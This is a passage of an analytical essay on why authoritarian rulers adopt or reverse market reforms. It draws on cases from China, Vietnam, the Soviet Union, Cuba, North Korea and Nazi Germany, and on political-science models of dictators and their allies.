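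The farmers acted before the government did. But peasants in Anhui had also farmed by household in 1961, after the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, and Mao stopped them the next year. Pressure from farmers had long existed, but it led to reform only when the leaders were willing to give way.

A common explanation for their willingness is that the party needed a new claim to rule after Mao died in 1976. The Cultural Revolution had discredited the party, and Deng Xiaoping could not rely on Mao's blessing, since he had soon displaced Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng. This explains why Deng wanted growth, but not why he chose markets. Hua wanted growth too, and he tried to get it by importing steelworks and chemical plants. *Corruption Driven Reform*, an article in a student journal, points out that some leaders proposed to refine the planning system instead, and that industry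 had grown by an average of 10 per cent a year from 1949 to 1980. That figure starts from an economy ruined by war and leaves out farming, where grain output per person was hardly higher in the late 1970s than twenty years earlier. Still, leaders who looked mainly at industry had no obvious reason to think that planning had failed.

The political scientist Susan Shirk argues that Chinese leaders competing to succeed Mao needed support from provincial and ministry officials, and could win it by handing out the benefits of reform. From 1980 provinces kept a larger share of the revenue they raised, so a provincial secretary gained from every profitable factory. Managers kept part of their factories' profits. Once a factory had delivered its quota at the plan price, it could sell the rest for whatever buyers would pay. Firms that received cheap steel under the plan therefore lost nothing, and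 steel mill managers gained from each extra ton. Officials who could obtain steel at the plan price also gained by reselling it.

Local evidence supports this. Morduch and Sicular (2000) used a survey that followed households in one rural county in northern China, and found that local officials' household incomes were tied to market liberalization. Shevchenko describes party officials who ran profit-making businesses themselves. But these gains better explain how the reform survived than how it started, since few officials could profit from markets before they existed.

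Provincial officials' stake in reform mattered after June 1989, when the army killed at least hundreds of protesters and bystanders in Beijing. Leaders who wanted to strengthen central planning tried to take revenue and investment decisions back from the provinces. Provincial leaders objected, and Deng restarted the reform in 1992. Output grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for three decades, and the party remains in power.

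### Vietnam follows its rule-breakers

After winning the war in 1975, Vietnam's communists tried to impose collective farming and state trade on the south. Many farmers there refused to join collectives, and managers of state firms across the country began trading outside the plan, a practice called "fence-breaking". The party legalized some of this in 1981. A botched reform of prices, wages and currency in 1985 led to inflation of several hundred per cent a year.

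Lê Duẩn, Vietnam's party leader, died in July 1986. His temporary successor, Trường Chinh, backed market reform, although in 1968 he had condemned a provincial secretary who let households farm under contract. That December a party congress adopted *đổi mới*, or "renovation". Farm households received long-term rights to land in 1988, and the government freed most prices in 1989. Vietnam, which had been importing rice, became a large exporter that year. Growth reached about 8 per cent a year in the mid-1990s, and the party kept its monopoly on power. Conservatives in the party and managers who relied on subsidies slowed the reform of state industry, but they had no rich foreign patron to pay for the old system after Soviet aid ended.

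### Soviet officials help themselves

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and first tried heavier investment and stricter discipline. A 1987 law gave managers of state firms more say over output and wages, and a 1988 law let people run "cooperatives", which were often in effect private businesses. Because most prices stayed fixed, managers could set up a cooperative, sell it their factory's goods at the low state price, and have it resell them for several times as much. Managers also raised wages faster than output grew, so people had more money to spend while shops had fewer goods to sell.

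In *Stealing the State*, Steven Solnick compares what followed to a bank run. In an invented example, a manager could take assets worth 40 but would lose a career worth 100 if punished, and the ministry can punish ten managers a year. If twenty are stealing, each faces a 50 per cent chance of punishment, an expected loss of 50, so a careful manager stays honest. If fifty are stealing, the chance falls to 20 per cent and the expected loss to 20, so the manager does better to join them before the assets are gone.

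Solnick's main cases are the party's youth league, the assignment of graduates to jobs and the military draft, so they give only indirect evidence about factories. Later events in Russian industry fit his account. According to *State Power, Institutional Change, and the Politics of Privatization in Russia*, insiders had acquired majority stakes in many of the firms the state was privatizing by the summer of 1993.

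Chinese officials also got rich from reform, but they didn't destroy the state, probably because the party could still dismiss them. In the Soviet Union, Gorbachev abolished most of the party's economic departments in 1988, held contested elections in 1989, and gave up the party's legal monopoly of power in 1990. Shirk argues that, broadly, China reformed its economy and left politics alone, while the Soviet Union tried the reverse. Soviet output fell in 1990 and much faster in 1991. In August 1991 the defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup to stop the country's break-up. The coup failed, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year.

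The two countries also differed in what farmers wanted. About seven in ten Chinese workers were in farming, and most of them had little to lose by leaving the collective. Soviet farm workers were a much smaller group, and they received wages and pensions and worked on heavily subsidized farms. When Gorbachev offered them leases on land, few accepted, and collective farm managers often obstructed those who tried.

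### Slow growth and new leaders

Military competition mattered most in the Soviet Union. Its generals had worried since the early 1980s that Western electronics would make their weapons obsolete. This gave them reason to want a better economy, but mainly to supply the army, and the defence minister turned against Gorbachev when reform threatened the state. Military competition is a poor explanation for China's reforms, because Deng ranked defence last among his "four modernizations" and cut the army by about a million men in the 1980s.

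Slow growth was a motive in all four countries, but it explains the timing poorly. Leonid Brezhnev's government tolerated the Soviet slowdown for almost two decades. In China, Vietnam and the Soviet Union, reform began within a few years of a long-serving leader's death, though in Hungary Kádár had ruled for more than eleven years when he launched his reforms. A new leader can blame the old one for the losses, and his own reputation is less tied to the existing system. But new leaders did not always reform. Kim Jong Il succeeded his father in North Korea in 1994, as a famine was beginning, and never adopted a programme like China's.

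### What Cuba's rulers would put up with

Cuba lost most of its foreign trade when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Output fell by about a fifth between 1989 and 1993 according to figures in *The Gatekeeper State* (Corrales 2004), and by a third according to other estimates. Food consumption fell from 3,109 calories per person per day in 1989 to 2,357 in 1996. The Communist Party discussed major reforms in 1991 but shelved them. It began to legalize dollars, farm markets and more self-employment only in 1993, after four years of decline, and it privatized no state enterprises.

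Planning did not cause all of these losses. Emily Morris, in *Unexpected Cuba*, criticises the mainstream view that anti-market policies caused the slump and that outside events were secondary. She has a point, because a market economy would also have shrunk if it had suddenly lost its main customer and its cheap oil. But whatever caused the slump, the government refused for years to let farmers sell freely, despite plain evidence that it needed more food.

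Corrales argues that the partial opening strengthened the regime. The few profitable jobs were in businesses with foreign connections, and the state decided who could work in them, so loyalty became more valuable. He infers from cabinet turnover that Fidel Castro eventually sided with opponents of reform. Among ministers in office early in 1996, nine of the fifteen who had joined during the reform years remained in 2002, compared with seventeen of the twenty-three who had joined before 1993. The numbers are small, and Corrales could not interview the ministers about their views.

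In *Cuba Under Raúl Castro*, Mesa-Lago and Pérez-López (2013) divide Cuban policy since 1959 into eight periods and see the 1990s as one swing among many.

| Years | Direction | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–66 | Mostly away from the market | Nationalization, then Soviet-style planning |
| 1966–70 | Away | Seizure of about 58,000 small businesses, including barber shops and food stands |
| 1971–85 | Towards | More use of pay as an incentive |
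| 1986–90 | Away | Closure of farmers' markets |
| 1991–96 | Towards | Legal dollars, farm markets and self-employment |
| 1997–2003 | Halt | Reform slows and stops |
| 2003–06 | Away | Partial reversal of the 1990s reforms |
| From 2007 | Towards | Raúl Castro's reforms |

In their account, Cuba's leaders freed markets when economic failure threatened the regime and took back control once they felt safe again. On economic grounds they would have kept the market policies, which brought moderate improvements, but they saw that people who earned a living without the state were harder to control. Fidel Castro also had ideological objections to inequality and unemployment, so it is difficult to tell from the pattern how much of each reversal was about power.

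Viable planning would have helped Castro in some of these crises but not others. He retreated in 1971 after a campaign to produce 10 million tons of sugar fell 15 per cent short and disrupted the rest of the economy. Planning that matched a market's output might have spared him that retreat. By 1991 he had lost his oil supplier and the buyer who overpaid for his sugar, and better planning could not have replaced either.

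### North Korea takes back the grain trade

North Korea's ration system broke down in the famine of the mid-1990s, which killed at least several hundred thousand people. Survivors bought food in private markets, which the government tolerated because it could not feed the population. The government tried more than once to regain control. In 2009 it exchanged only a limited amount of old money for new, which wiped out much of the traders' savings, and it closed markets. Food became so scarce that it soon let them reopen.

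The latest attempt has gone further. Ishimaru (2026), who reports for the Japanese news agency ASIAPRESS through contacts inside the country, dates the first trials of state grain shops to about 2019. By the end of 2021, the shops were selling each household about ten days' supply a month at roughly two-thirds of the market price. A December 2022 law set fines of 1 million won for individuals who sold grain on the black market (Daily NK, *N. Korea tightens state control over grain trade through legal reform*). In January 2023, the authorities banned sales of rice and corn in markets.

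The extent of the ban is uncertain. Kang and Ishimaru (2023) confirmed it in four northern cities and thought it was probably nationwide. *Behind North Korea's Efforts to Monopolize Its Food Supply* (Lauler, 2023) found the evidence for a nationwide ban unclear. A contact in the north-east told ASIAPRESS (2025) that officials were threatening to confiscate any privately traded grain.

At first the state banned the trade without having enough grain to replace it. The shops became more reliable in 2025. Ishimaru and Kang (2026) report that the shops' sales in two northern cities roughly doubled from January 2025 to January 2026. Analysts interviewed by Daily NK (2026) credit a better harvest. They also say that private markets survive and that wealthier people still buy better rice there.

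The harvest explanation seems incomplete. South Korean estimates put North Korea's food output at 4.9 million tons in 2025, up from 4.78 million. That increase is less than 5 kilos a year for each of the country's roughly 26 million people. Unless most of it went to the shops, the state must also have collected grain that farms and firms used to sell or keep. However, two cities are a small sample, and nobody outside the country can measure its harvest well.

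The controls have not made food cheap. Ishimaru's contacts say that most people can now find grain in the shops but struggle to afford it. Experts cited in The Korea Daily's *North Koreans say soaring rice prices ‘scarier than U.S. weapons’* blame the new controls for a steep rise in rice prices. The government also seems to have meant the changes to increase its revenue. The Lowy Institute's *North Korea*, a commentary on the ban, argues that a regime this durable can adopt policies that harm its people without suffering the consequences. The timing fits that argument. When the government closed the border in 2020 because of the pandemic, it cut private traders off from Chinese goods and left the state in charge of imports.

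### Cuba opens up again

Cuba gave up some control while North Korea was taking it back. In 2021 it legalized private firms with up to 100 employees, the first in half a century. By June 2026 more than 10,000 of these firms employed a third of the workforce, according to Boursorama's *Cuba adopte un programme de réformes marquant un virage économique historique* (2026). A 2024 decree listed activities closed to private firms. In July 2026 the government replaced that list with a much shorter one, according to Rojas's *Cuban Government Claims Economic Reforms Aim to Benefit the Population* (2026).

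By then the regime was in danger. In January the United States had removed Nicolás Maduro, Cuba's ally in Venezuela, and begun an oil blockade. CBS News' *Cuba approves unprecedented free-market reforms in effort to stave off economic collapse* reports that only one oil tanker had reached the island that year and that some power cuts lasted more than 30 hours. On 18 June the National Assembly approved 176 measures. Under them, foreign investors no longer needed the state as a partner, and private investors could buy stakes in state companies. Prime Minister Manuel Marrero called the market "an instrument for the efficient allocation of resources" in a speech quoted by Geo News' *Cuban lawmakers approve sweeping reforms to socialist model amid US pressure* (2026). President Miguel Díaz-Canel said the aim was to preserve socialism and denied acting under American pressure.

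Cuba's government kept several ways to take back control. According to Infobae's *Cuba autoriza la creación de empresas privadas de más de 100 trabajadores* (2026), a September decree lets firms employ more than 100 people and set their own prices within official limits, but they need a ministry's permission to import or export. 14ymedio's *El Gobierno cubano autoriza la “empresa privada de gran tamaño”* (2026) reports that the state must keep a majority stake in "strategic" companies and that provinces have already brought back some price controls. The Cuban economist Pedro Monreal argues in 14ymedio's *El régimen cubano sigue en su empeño de reformar la economía* (2026) that liberalization will stay limited as long as the state controls the rules of access.

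Private business has nevertheless grown quickly. Monthly approvals of new firms rose from 87 to 962 after local governments took over the decision, according to *Consejo de Ministros* by the state broadcaster Perlavisión. At the end of November 2026, Cuba had 18,235 small and medium private firms and 59 larger ones. Marrero admitted that the reforms had not yet improved foreign-currency earnings or reduced the deficit, according to 14ymedio's *El Gobierno cubano lamenta que las 176 reformas no hayan mejorado*.

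If the earlier pattern holds, the Cuban government will tighten the rules again when it feels safer. Few of its officials would have a financial reason to object, since the September decree bars them from owning or managing private firms, whereas Chinese officials profited from the market. But closing private firms would do far more damage than it did in 1968, when most of the businesses closed were tiny and the Soviet Union, which was still sending oil, covered part of Castro's losses. Unless Díaz-Canel found a similar patron, he would put a third of the workforce out of a job without being able to feed them.

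## Can a ruler control an economy without planning it?

Nazi Germany left most factories, farms and shops in private hands, but the government decided much of what they produced. It did this without anything like the system of balances used by Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. If a state can direct an economy this way, a ruler who wants economic control does not have to wait for planning to work.

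### How the Nazi state directed private firms

The Nazis inherited one of their most useful controls, the rationing of foreign currency, from an earlier government that had introduced it during the banking crisis of 1931. They kept the mark overvalued, so importers always wanted more foreign currency than the central bank had. From 1934, government offices decided which imports the bank would provide currency for. An official could stop a mill from weaving by refusing it the currency to import cotton, without needing a law that restricted cloth production.

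Officials later rationed domestic materials in much the same way. *Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s* (Temin, 1991) describes a mine in the Ruhr that wanted to expand in 1937. It received a standard form fixing the type and amount of steel it could buy, with a control number that gave the order's priority. The form also carried a warning that acquiring materials for any purpose outside the government's programme was economic sabotage, which could mean a concentration camp or death.

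The government banned trade unions in 1933 and had its officials set wages. In October 1936 it froze prices. It also limited dividends to 6 per cent and raised the tax on company profits from 20 per cent in 1935 to 55 per cent in 1942. Many companies built up large reserves because they could not pay the money out, but they needed official allocations of steel, building materials and labour before they could spend it on construction. Farmers could not sell their land, and they had to deliver quotas to marketing boards at fixed prices.

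The state also paid companies to produce what it wanted. In December 1933 it guaranteed IG Farben, the country's largest chemical company, a price for synthetic petrol for ten years that would cover its costs and a 5 per cent return. Imported petrol was far cheaper, so the company had little reason to expand production without the guarantee.

In 1936 Hitler put Hermann Göring in charge of a Four-Year Plan to prepare Germany for war and make it less dependent on imports. The plan set production targets for steel, aluminium, explosives, rubber, fuel and other goods, and managers from private companies helped run it. But the planners did not check the targets against one another, as Soviet planners tried to do with material balances. By 1937 the quotas for steel use exceeded output by so much that Göring considered giving up planning altogether.

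Owners could see from two well-known cases what refusing to cooperate might lead to. In 1933 the government forced Hugo Junkers to give up his aircraft company. In 1937 the Ruhr steel companies would not use the low-grade iron ore at Salzgitter because it was unprofitable. Göring took over the ore fields and founded a state company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, to mine and smelt it. According to Hayes's *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, the steelmakers stopped resisting when Göring indicated that he would use the sabotage laws against their leaders. By 1941 the Reichswerke employed more than half a million people.

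### Who kept their property

The Nazi state expropriated Jewish owners. Germany had about 100,000 Jewish-owned businesses in 1933. By the spring of 1938, boycotts, threats and official harassment had forced well over half of them to close or to sell, usually for much less than they were worth. After the pogrom of November 1938, the government barred Jews from running shops and workshops and could order the sale of whatever they still owned. Rival firms profited, as did the banks that financed the purchases.

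Other owners generally kept legal title, and some acquired firms that the state had owned. *Against the mainstream* (Bel 2010) shows that Germany was the only Western capitalist country to privatize systematically in the 1930s. The state had rescued the big commercial banks after the crash of 1931 and bought a large block of shares in the country's main steel group in 1932. Between 1935 and 1937 the Nazi government sold its shares in Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and Dresdner Bank, and in steel, shipbuilding and shipping. From April 1934 to March 1938 the known sales raised at least 595.5 million Reichsmarks, about 1.4 per cent of the government's revenue.

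Bel attributes the sales mainly to the cost of rearmament and the wish for political support from business. The government gave up little control by selling, because a 1934 law let it supervise private banks closely. Bel also counts the transfer of welfare and labour services to Nazi party organizations as privatization, which is questionable. A ruling party that collects compulsory "donations" and decides who receives winter relief has gained economic control, even if the money no longer passes through the state budget.

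### Freedom to refuse

Historians agree that the Nazi state had no comprehensive central plan and that most non-Jewish owners kept their firms, but they disagree about how much those owners could decide. Temin thinks ownership meant little because the state controlled prices, investment and materials, and backed every contract with the threat of terror. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, reply that firms still had ample freedom to choose what to make and where to invest, and that the state generally respected freedom of contract even for war-related projects.

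Their main evidence is the contracts between firms and the state. A firm could put its own money into a plant in return for a guaranteed price, share the risk with the state, or run a plant that the state paid for and owned. Suppose a plant costs 10 million marks, and military orders will earn back 6 million. A firm will want to own the plant if it expects another 5 million from civilian customers afterwards, but will want the state to own it if it expects only 1 million. If firms chose contracts on this basis, they still expected an ordinary peacetime market, and the state was paying them to do things they would otherwise have refused.

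Some firms refused to do what the regime wanted. In 1939 IG Farben turned down a request from the economics ministry to make more rayon for tyres, and it was unwilling to put much of its own money into a third synthetic rubber plant that the regime urgently wanted. The machine-maker Froriep would not expand until the government gave it better tax terms, which the government did.

Hayes, a historian of IG Farben and of the metals and chemicals company Degussa, thinks this account leaves out industrialists' fear of the state. In October 1938 Göring demanded that industry raise its exports by a billion marks, and threatened to appoint a commissioner with power to seize whole sectors if it failed. The minutes of a meeting of leading industrialists that month record the view that if the state found their performance unsatisfactory, "an expropriation will not be avoidable". They were speaking privately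 at the time, not making excuses to a post-war court.

More often, executives feared losing their markets. IG Farben could say no to the state, as Buchheim and Scherner maintain, but when it was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibres earlier in the 1930s, the state backed five new competitors.

State support also divided companies internally. The chairmen of IG Farben and Degussa both tried to cut investment in 1938–39, because new plants were using up their companies' reserves, and both failed. Division heads wanted to keep expanding with government help and had allies in the ministries.

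Hayes's best evidence concerns projects that firms wanted and the state did not. Early in 1939 Degussa applied to build plants for metallic sodium and hydrogen peroxide, chemicals in which it led the German market. Johannes Eckell, the official responsible for the chemical industry, withheld permits and materials until 1942, and Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in both products. Studying only how firms responded to government requests would miss this kind of control, because Degussa had not refused any.

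Buchheim and Scherner (2009) replied to Hayes in the same issue of the journal, in *Corporate freedom of action in Nazi Germany*. Schanetzky, in *Big Steel and World War II*, writes that how much freedom firms had is still controversial. Hayes is more convincing about the largest companies, though much of his detailed evidence comes from chemicals, an industry the armed forces depended on. A furniture-maker may have had more freedom, or may only have received less steel.

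The regime got its weapons from private companies, whether it did so largely by paying them, as Buchheim and Scherner argue, or by both paying and threatening them, as Hayes argues. The dispute therefore matters less to a ruler than to someone judging the guilt of German businessmen.

### What the controls produced

Temin's figures suggest that German controls directed output towards the state's purposes about as well as Soviet planning did. By 1937 the two countries divided their output almost identically, although the Soviet Union had been much less industrial in 1928.

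| Share of output, 1937 | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 56% | 61% |
| Investment | 23% | 21% |
| Government services, including defence | 20% | 18% |

German output was 45 per cent higher in 1938 than in 1928, but consumption per head was only about 5 per cent higher. Between 1935 and 1939, at 1944 prices, Germany made an average of $2.4 billion worth of munitions a year and the Soviet Union $1.6 billion.

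These figures show that a dictator could hold down consumption and build an enormous arms industry while private shareholders owned most of the country's firms. Stalin abolished private industry to move resources out of consumption, but Hitler did not need to. Germany began with better factories and more skilled workers than the Soviet Union, so the figures do not show that its system was more efficient.

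Temin also explains why taxes and subsidies alone might not have been enough. A government preparing for war cannot be sure how many shells a given price will bring, and it loses a great deal if it ends up with too few. Taxes high enough to take nearly all the growth in incomes would also have been expensive to collect and might have provoked resistance. The Nazis used financial incentives where they worked and otherwise gave orders.

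One clear advantage of private ownership over the Soviet system was that it gave managers a longer-term interest in their firms. A Soviet manager typically stayed in a post for about three years and had little reason to start research that would take ten years to produce results, while a German manager could own shares and leave them to his children. Temin thinks this made little difference in the 1930s, when Soviet industry was still copying Western technology, but would have mattered more later.

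Nobody knows how long the German arrangement could have lasted, because it existed for only twelve years, nearly six of them at war. The historian Harold James, whom Temin cites, speculated that without a war Germany would have ended up much like the Soviet Union, with low wages and increasingly shoddy goods. *German Industry in the Nazi Period*, a volume Buchheim edited, finds that the controls caused friction, which the government tried to fix with more controls.

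### Party and business in China

China has combined private enterprise with one-party rule for decades. In *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that the state intervened mainly to develop the economy in the early years of reform, but that under Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, it increasingly intervenes to protect the party's hold on power. It does so in private firms as well as state-owned ones.

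The party has members inside most sizeable companies. Its constitution requires any workplace with at least three full members to form a cell, and company law requires firms to accommodate the cell's activities. By the party's own count, nearly three-quarters of private firms had a cell in 2017. Many cells do little more than hold study sessions and social events, so the count exaggerates the party's influence on business decisions. But a cell gives the party people inside the firm it can call on if it wants more information or influence.

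A state can gain power over a company through a shareholding so small that it would give an ordinary investor almost no influence. In 2021 a fund linked to China's internet regulator bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which created TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Other state funds have made similar investments in subsidiaries of Weibo, a social network, and Alibaba.

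State investment funds put in much larger sums, to build up industries rather than to supervise what people read. In 2020 the city of Hefei led a 7-billion-yuan investment in NIO, an electric-car maker that was running out of cash, and NIO moved its Chinese headquarters there. In December 2025 the government launched a national venture-capital fund for chips, quantum technology and other fields it has chosen, and it hopes the fund will attract about a trillion yuan. A founder who needs capital therefore has a reason to work on what the government wants, even without an order.

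These funds can also waste money. Many cities backed the same industries, and in January 2025 the central government told local officials to stop setting up funds just to lure companies from one another.

### The action against technology firms

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Ten days later they suspended a planned share sale of more than $34 billion by Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for preventing merchants from selling on rival sites.

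That summer the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York. Within days the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app, and within a year Didi left the New York exchange. In July 2021 the government also banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, which destroyed most of a large industry.

Some of these measures had ordinary justifications. Ant arranged a vast number of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. Alibaba had punished merchants for using its competitors. But the speed and secrecy of the campaign affected founders in a way that a normal competition case would not have, and many stepped down or became much quieter. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

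The government achieved this without nationalizing Alibaba or giving it an output target. The company kept deciding what to sell and at what price, and later became one of China's leading AI developers.

The campaign was expensive, however. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value in 2021. Venture investment later fell sharply, although the property slump and American restrictions also contributed. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue that when the party reaches into private firms, other governments start treating those firms as arms of the Chinese state and restrict their investments and purchases.

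By 2025 the government was trying to restore confidence. Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, in February, and a law to promote the private economy took effect in May. The law promises private firms fair competition and forbids officials to impose fines without a legal basis, but it also affirms the party's leadership. Chinese courts answer to the party, so entrepreneurs cannot rely on them to enforce those promises.

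### What viable planning could still add

Rulers who can direct private firms have less to gain from viable planning than the four-step claim implies. They already decide a good deal about who produces and who earns, while owners supply the effort and bear many of the losses. How much rulers would gain from planning depends on the cost of directing firms, which the earlier numerical example put at 5 per cent of output. With the other numbers unchanged, a ruler would prefer viable planning once that cost rose above about 9 per cent. The Chinese campaign suggests that frightened owners could push the cost that high, but nobody has measured it reliably.

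Planning could also give a ruler more bargaining power over owners. Suppose a factory produces 100 units a year for the state, and would produce only 70 if the state seized it. The owner can then demand a payment worth up to 30 units. If the state could run the factory just as well, the owner could not demand any payment. A ruler might therefore keep more of what private firms produce without nationalizing any of them.

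In 1939 the Nazi regime carried out Göring's threat against the German coal industry and appointed a commissioner, Paul Walter, who could dictate how much coal the mines produced and who received it. Walter was incompetent, and the head of the Reichswerke pushed him aside two years later. Buchheim argues that industrialists never took the threat of nationalization very seriously, because carrying it out would have hurt the regime more than it helped. Hayes disputes that, but on either view, a competent replacement for the mine-owners would have made the threat more frightening.

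A ruler may also worry that owners will turn against him. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had supported Hitler before 1933, opposed the war and fled to Switzerland in September 1939. The state confiscated his fortune, and the steelworks kept running under their managers. Losing one owner did the regime little harm, but the regime could not have dismissed every industrialist and manager at once without damaging arms production. If planning worked, a ruler could remove disloyal owners before they acted and lose little output.

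Better calculation would also help a ruler who keeps private ownership. Göring allocated more steel than Germany could make, and a planning system might have caught the mistake before firms began building. In China, such a system might show that ten cities were each about to finance the same kind of battery factory. AI would make it easier for the state to direct private firms, which would give rulers one more reason not to abolish them.

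## When do a ruler's own allies prevent centralization?

A ruler with full control of the economy could take away any ally's livelihood, which gives his allies a reason to resist centralization. Even a salary as large as the income they lost would leave them more dependent on him, because he could stop paying it. A minister's cousin who holds the only licence to import sugar, for example, has customers and savings of his own that a salary would not replace. Allies may therefore oppose a takeover, or remove the ruler before he attempts one, even if the planned economy would produce as much as the market.

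Rulers have to take this threat seriously. Of 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War, insiders removed 205 in coups and popular uprisings removed 32, according to Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012).

### A promise that no court enforces

An earlier article by Svolik, *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models the bargain between a dictator and his allies. They agree to share power, but the dictator can use his position to take more than his share, and the allies can punish him only by staging a coup. They also can't be sure whether he is taking more. When he dismisses a minister, he may be getting rid of an incompetent or making room for a follower. Because a coup may fail, the allies put up with some suspicious acts. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still credibly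 threaten the ruler, and "established" once he has gained so much power that they can't.

Suppose each ally receives 10 a year and would receive only 2 after a full takeover. A coup has a 60 per cent chance of restoring the 10, and allies get nothing if it fails. Rebelling against a sudden takeover is then worth 6 on average, which is more than 2, so the allies rebel. Now suppose the ruler instead cuts their income by 1 each year, and each cut lowers a coup's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Rebelling is worth 5 when the allies receive 9, and 4 when they receive 8, so allies who consider only the current year never rebel. Allies who foresaw the later cuts would rebel at the first one, but it is hard to tell from the first cut whether more will follow.

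Guriev and Sonin (2007) ask in *Dictators and Oligarchs* why rich men would accept a ruler strong enough to rob them. In their model, two oligarchs can either produce or use bribed judges and officials to steal. Suppose they earn 5 each if both produce and 3 each if both steal. If only one steals, he gets 7 and his victim gets 1. Each earns more by stealing, regardless of what the other does, so without a ruler to protect property, both steal and earn 3. Protecting property would cost the ruler 1 and raise the oligarchs' joint income from 6 to 10, a net gain of 3.

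Either oligarch can remove a weak ruler on his own. If such a ruler protected property, each oligarch would be tempted to overthrow him and steal while the other was still producing, because he would get 7 instead of 5. To prevent this, the ruler would have to leave each of them 2 better off and pay 1 for enforcement, so he lets them steal. A strong ruler, whom the oligarchs can remove only by acting together, protects property from thieves. But he needs the support of only one oligarch, so he can take everything from the other.

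Let *a* be the oligarchs' bargaining power, meaning the chance that one of them, and not the ruler, makes the final offer when they divide the year's income. Let *G* be the net gain from protecting property and *s* what each oligarch earns when both steal. If replacing a ruler costs nothing, the oligarchs choose a strong one when

*aG* > (1 − *a*)*s*.

When *G* and *s* are both 3, the allies want a strong ruler only if *a* is above one-half. If *a* is 0.4, they choose a weak ruler and give up a gain of 3 every year, because no ruler can promise both to stop the stealing and to steal nothing himself.

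The same difficulty would arise with viable planning. It could leave enough output for a ruler to pay all his allies what they had before. But if it also made the allies less necessary, they would lose bargaining power. Allies whose *a* was about to fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would stop wanting a strong ruler, even though the gain on offer had not changed.

A ruler's allies would also have trouble correcting a mistake. In the model, the two oligarchs can't remove a strong ruler even when both want to, because he can always bribe one to abandon the other. They are therefore more cautious when the future is uncertain. Guriev and Sonin apply this to Russia, where most of the oligarchs backed Vladimir Putin's first bid for the presidency because he promised law and order. Of the seven bankers who had dominated business and politics in 1996, one had lost influence before Putin took office, two later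 went into exile and one went to prison.

The model leaves out ways a ruler might make his promises believable. *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* argues that a ruling party can make them believable if it controls access to posts and its members expect it to last. An official passed over this year then has reason to wait for his turn. Boix and Svolik (2009) add that parties and councils restrain a ruler only if his allies could still rebel. But an ally with a real share of power is also better placed to overthrow the ruler, which Paine calls the threat-enhancing effect.

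A strong party could make centralization easier, because officials might give up private income in return for posts they expected to keep. That may be one reason communist parties managed to centralize when other rulers did not.

### Allies who resist markets

A ruler's allies oppose either state control or the market, depending on where their money comes from. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014), in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership*, argue that officials who own businesses and might lose office want secure property rights because they would need them after leaving. Chinese provincial officials with a stake in profitable factories defended reform after 1989. But officials who hand out jobs in state companies have the opposite interest, because a market would let their followers earn a living without them.

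In *The road to repression*, political scientist José Kaire (2025) examines what happens when a dictator opens the economy against the wishes of such officials. Kaire compares autocracies statistically and studies the histories of particular countries, and finds that many dictatorships became more violent after they liberalized. Milton Friedman and Hayek had expected economic freedom to weaken dictatorship by giving people incomes that the state did not control.

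He explains this by the ruler's need to keep his allies' support. Liberalization may enrich business owners and opposition leaders who later force their way into politics. If the party and the army could stage a coup, the ruler has to compensate them, which he can do by cracking down on the opposition to assure them that newcomers won't displace them. The crackdown also lets him keep the reforms that foreign governments and lenders demand. If his allies are too weak to rebel, he can liberalize without compensating them.

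In a 2026 interview, *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire says that about half of all autocracies became more repressive after opening their economies. He also says that most of the dictatorships that liberalized became more repressive. These claims can both be true because some autocracies never liberalized. For example, if 80 out of 100 autocracies had liberalized and 50 of those had become more repressive, that would be half of all autocracies but 63 per cent of those that liberalized.

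Such figures don't show that the allies caused the repression. Governments often liberalize in an economic crisis, when they are also raising food prices and facing riots, so they might have become more repressive anyway. The comparison between strong and weak elites is better evidence. A 2019 article by Kaire, which PoliSciData's *Compensating Autocrats* summarizes, found that liberalization went with more repression only where elites could credibly threaten to rebel. Protests over food prices would not obviously produce that difference.

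Mexico is one of Kaire's main cases. Between the 1982 debt crisis and the early 1990s, the ruling party, the PRI, cut state enterprises from more than 1,100 to fewer than 300 and opened the country to trade. Party bosses and union leaders had used state companies to reward their followers. According to Kaire, presidents compensated them for the reforms by repressing an opposition the party had long tolerated.

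This is plausible, but the opposition had also become more dangerous. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, who had left the PRI over its policies, won 31 per cent of the vote in the 1988 presidential election even by the official count, which many Mexicans thought fraudulent. A president might have cracked down on him even without restless party bosses to satisfy.

Either way, the party bosses did not stop the reforms. If they accepted repression in exchange, allies of a ruler who centralizes may also accept something other than their old income, such as protection from prosecution or other people's property.

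### Stalin and the men who had helped him

Stalin centralized the economy with his allies' support and killed many of them afterwards. As the party's general secretary, he controlled appointments, so many provincial officials owed him their posts. In the 1920s he used their votes to defeat one group of rivals after another. Bukharin helped him defeat the earlier groups. In July 1928 Bukharin secretly met Lev Kamenev, one of the men they had defeated, and told him that Stalin changed his theories depending on whom he wanted to get rid of. By then Bukharin could no longer find enough supporters. The party removed him from the Politburo in November 1929, just as forced collectivization was beginning, and Stalin had him shot in 1938.

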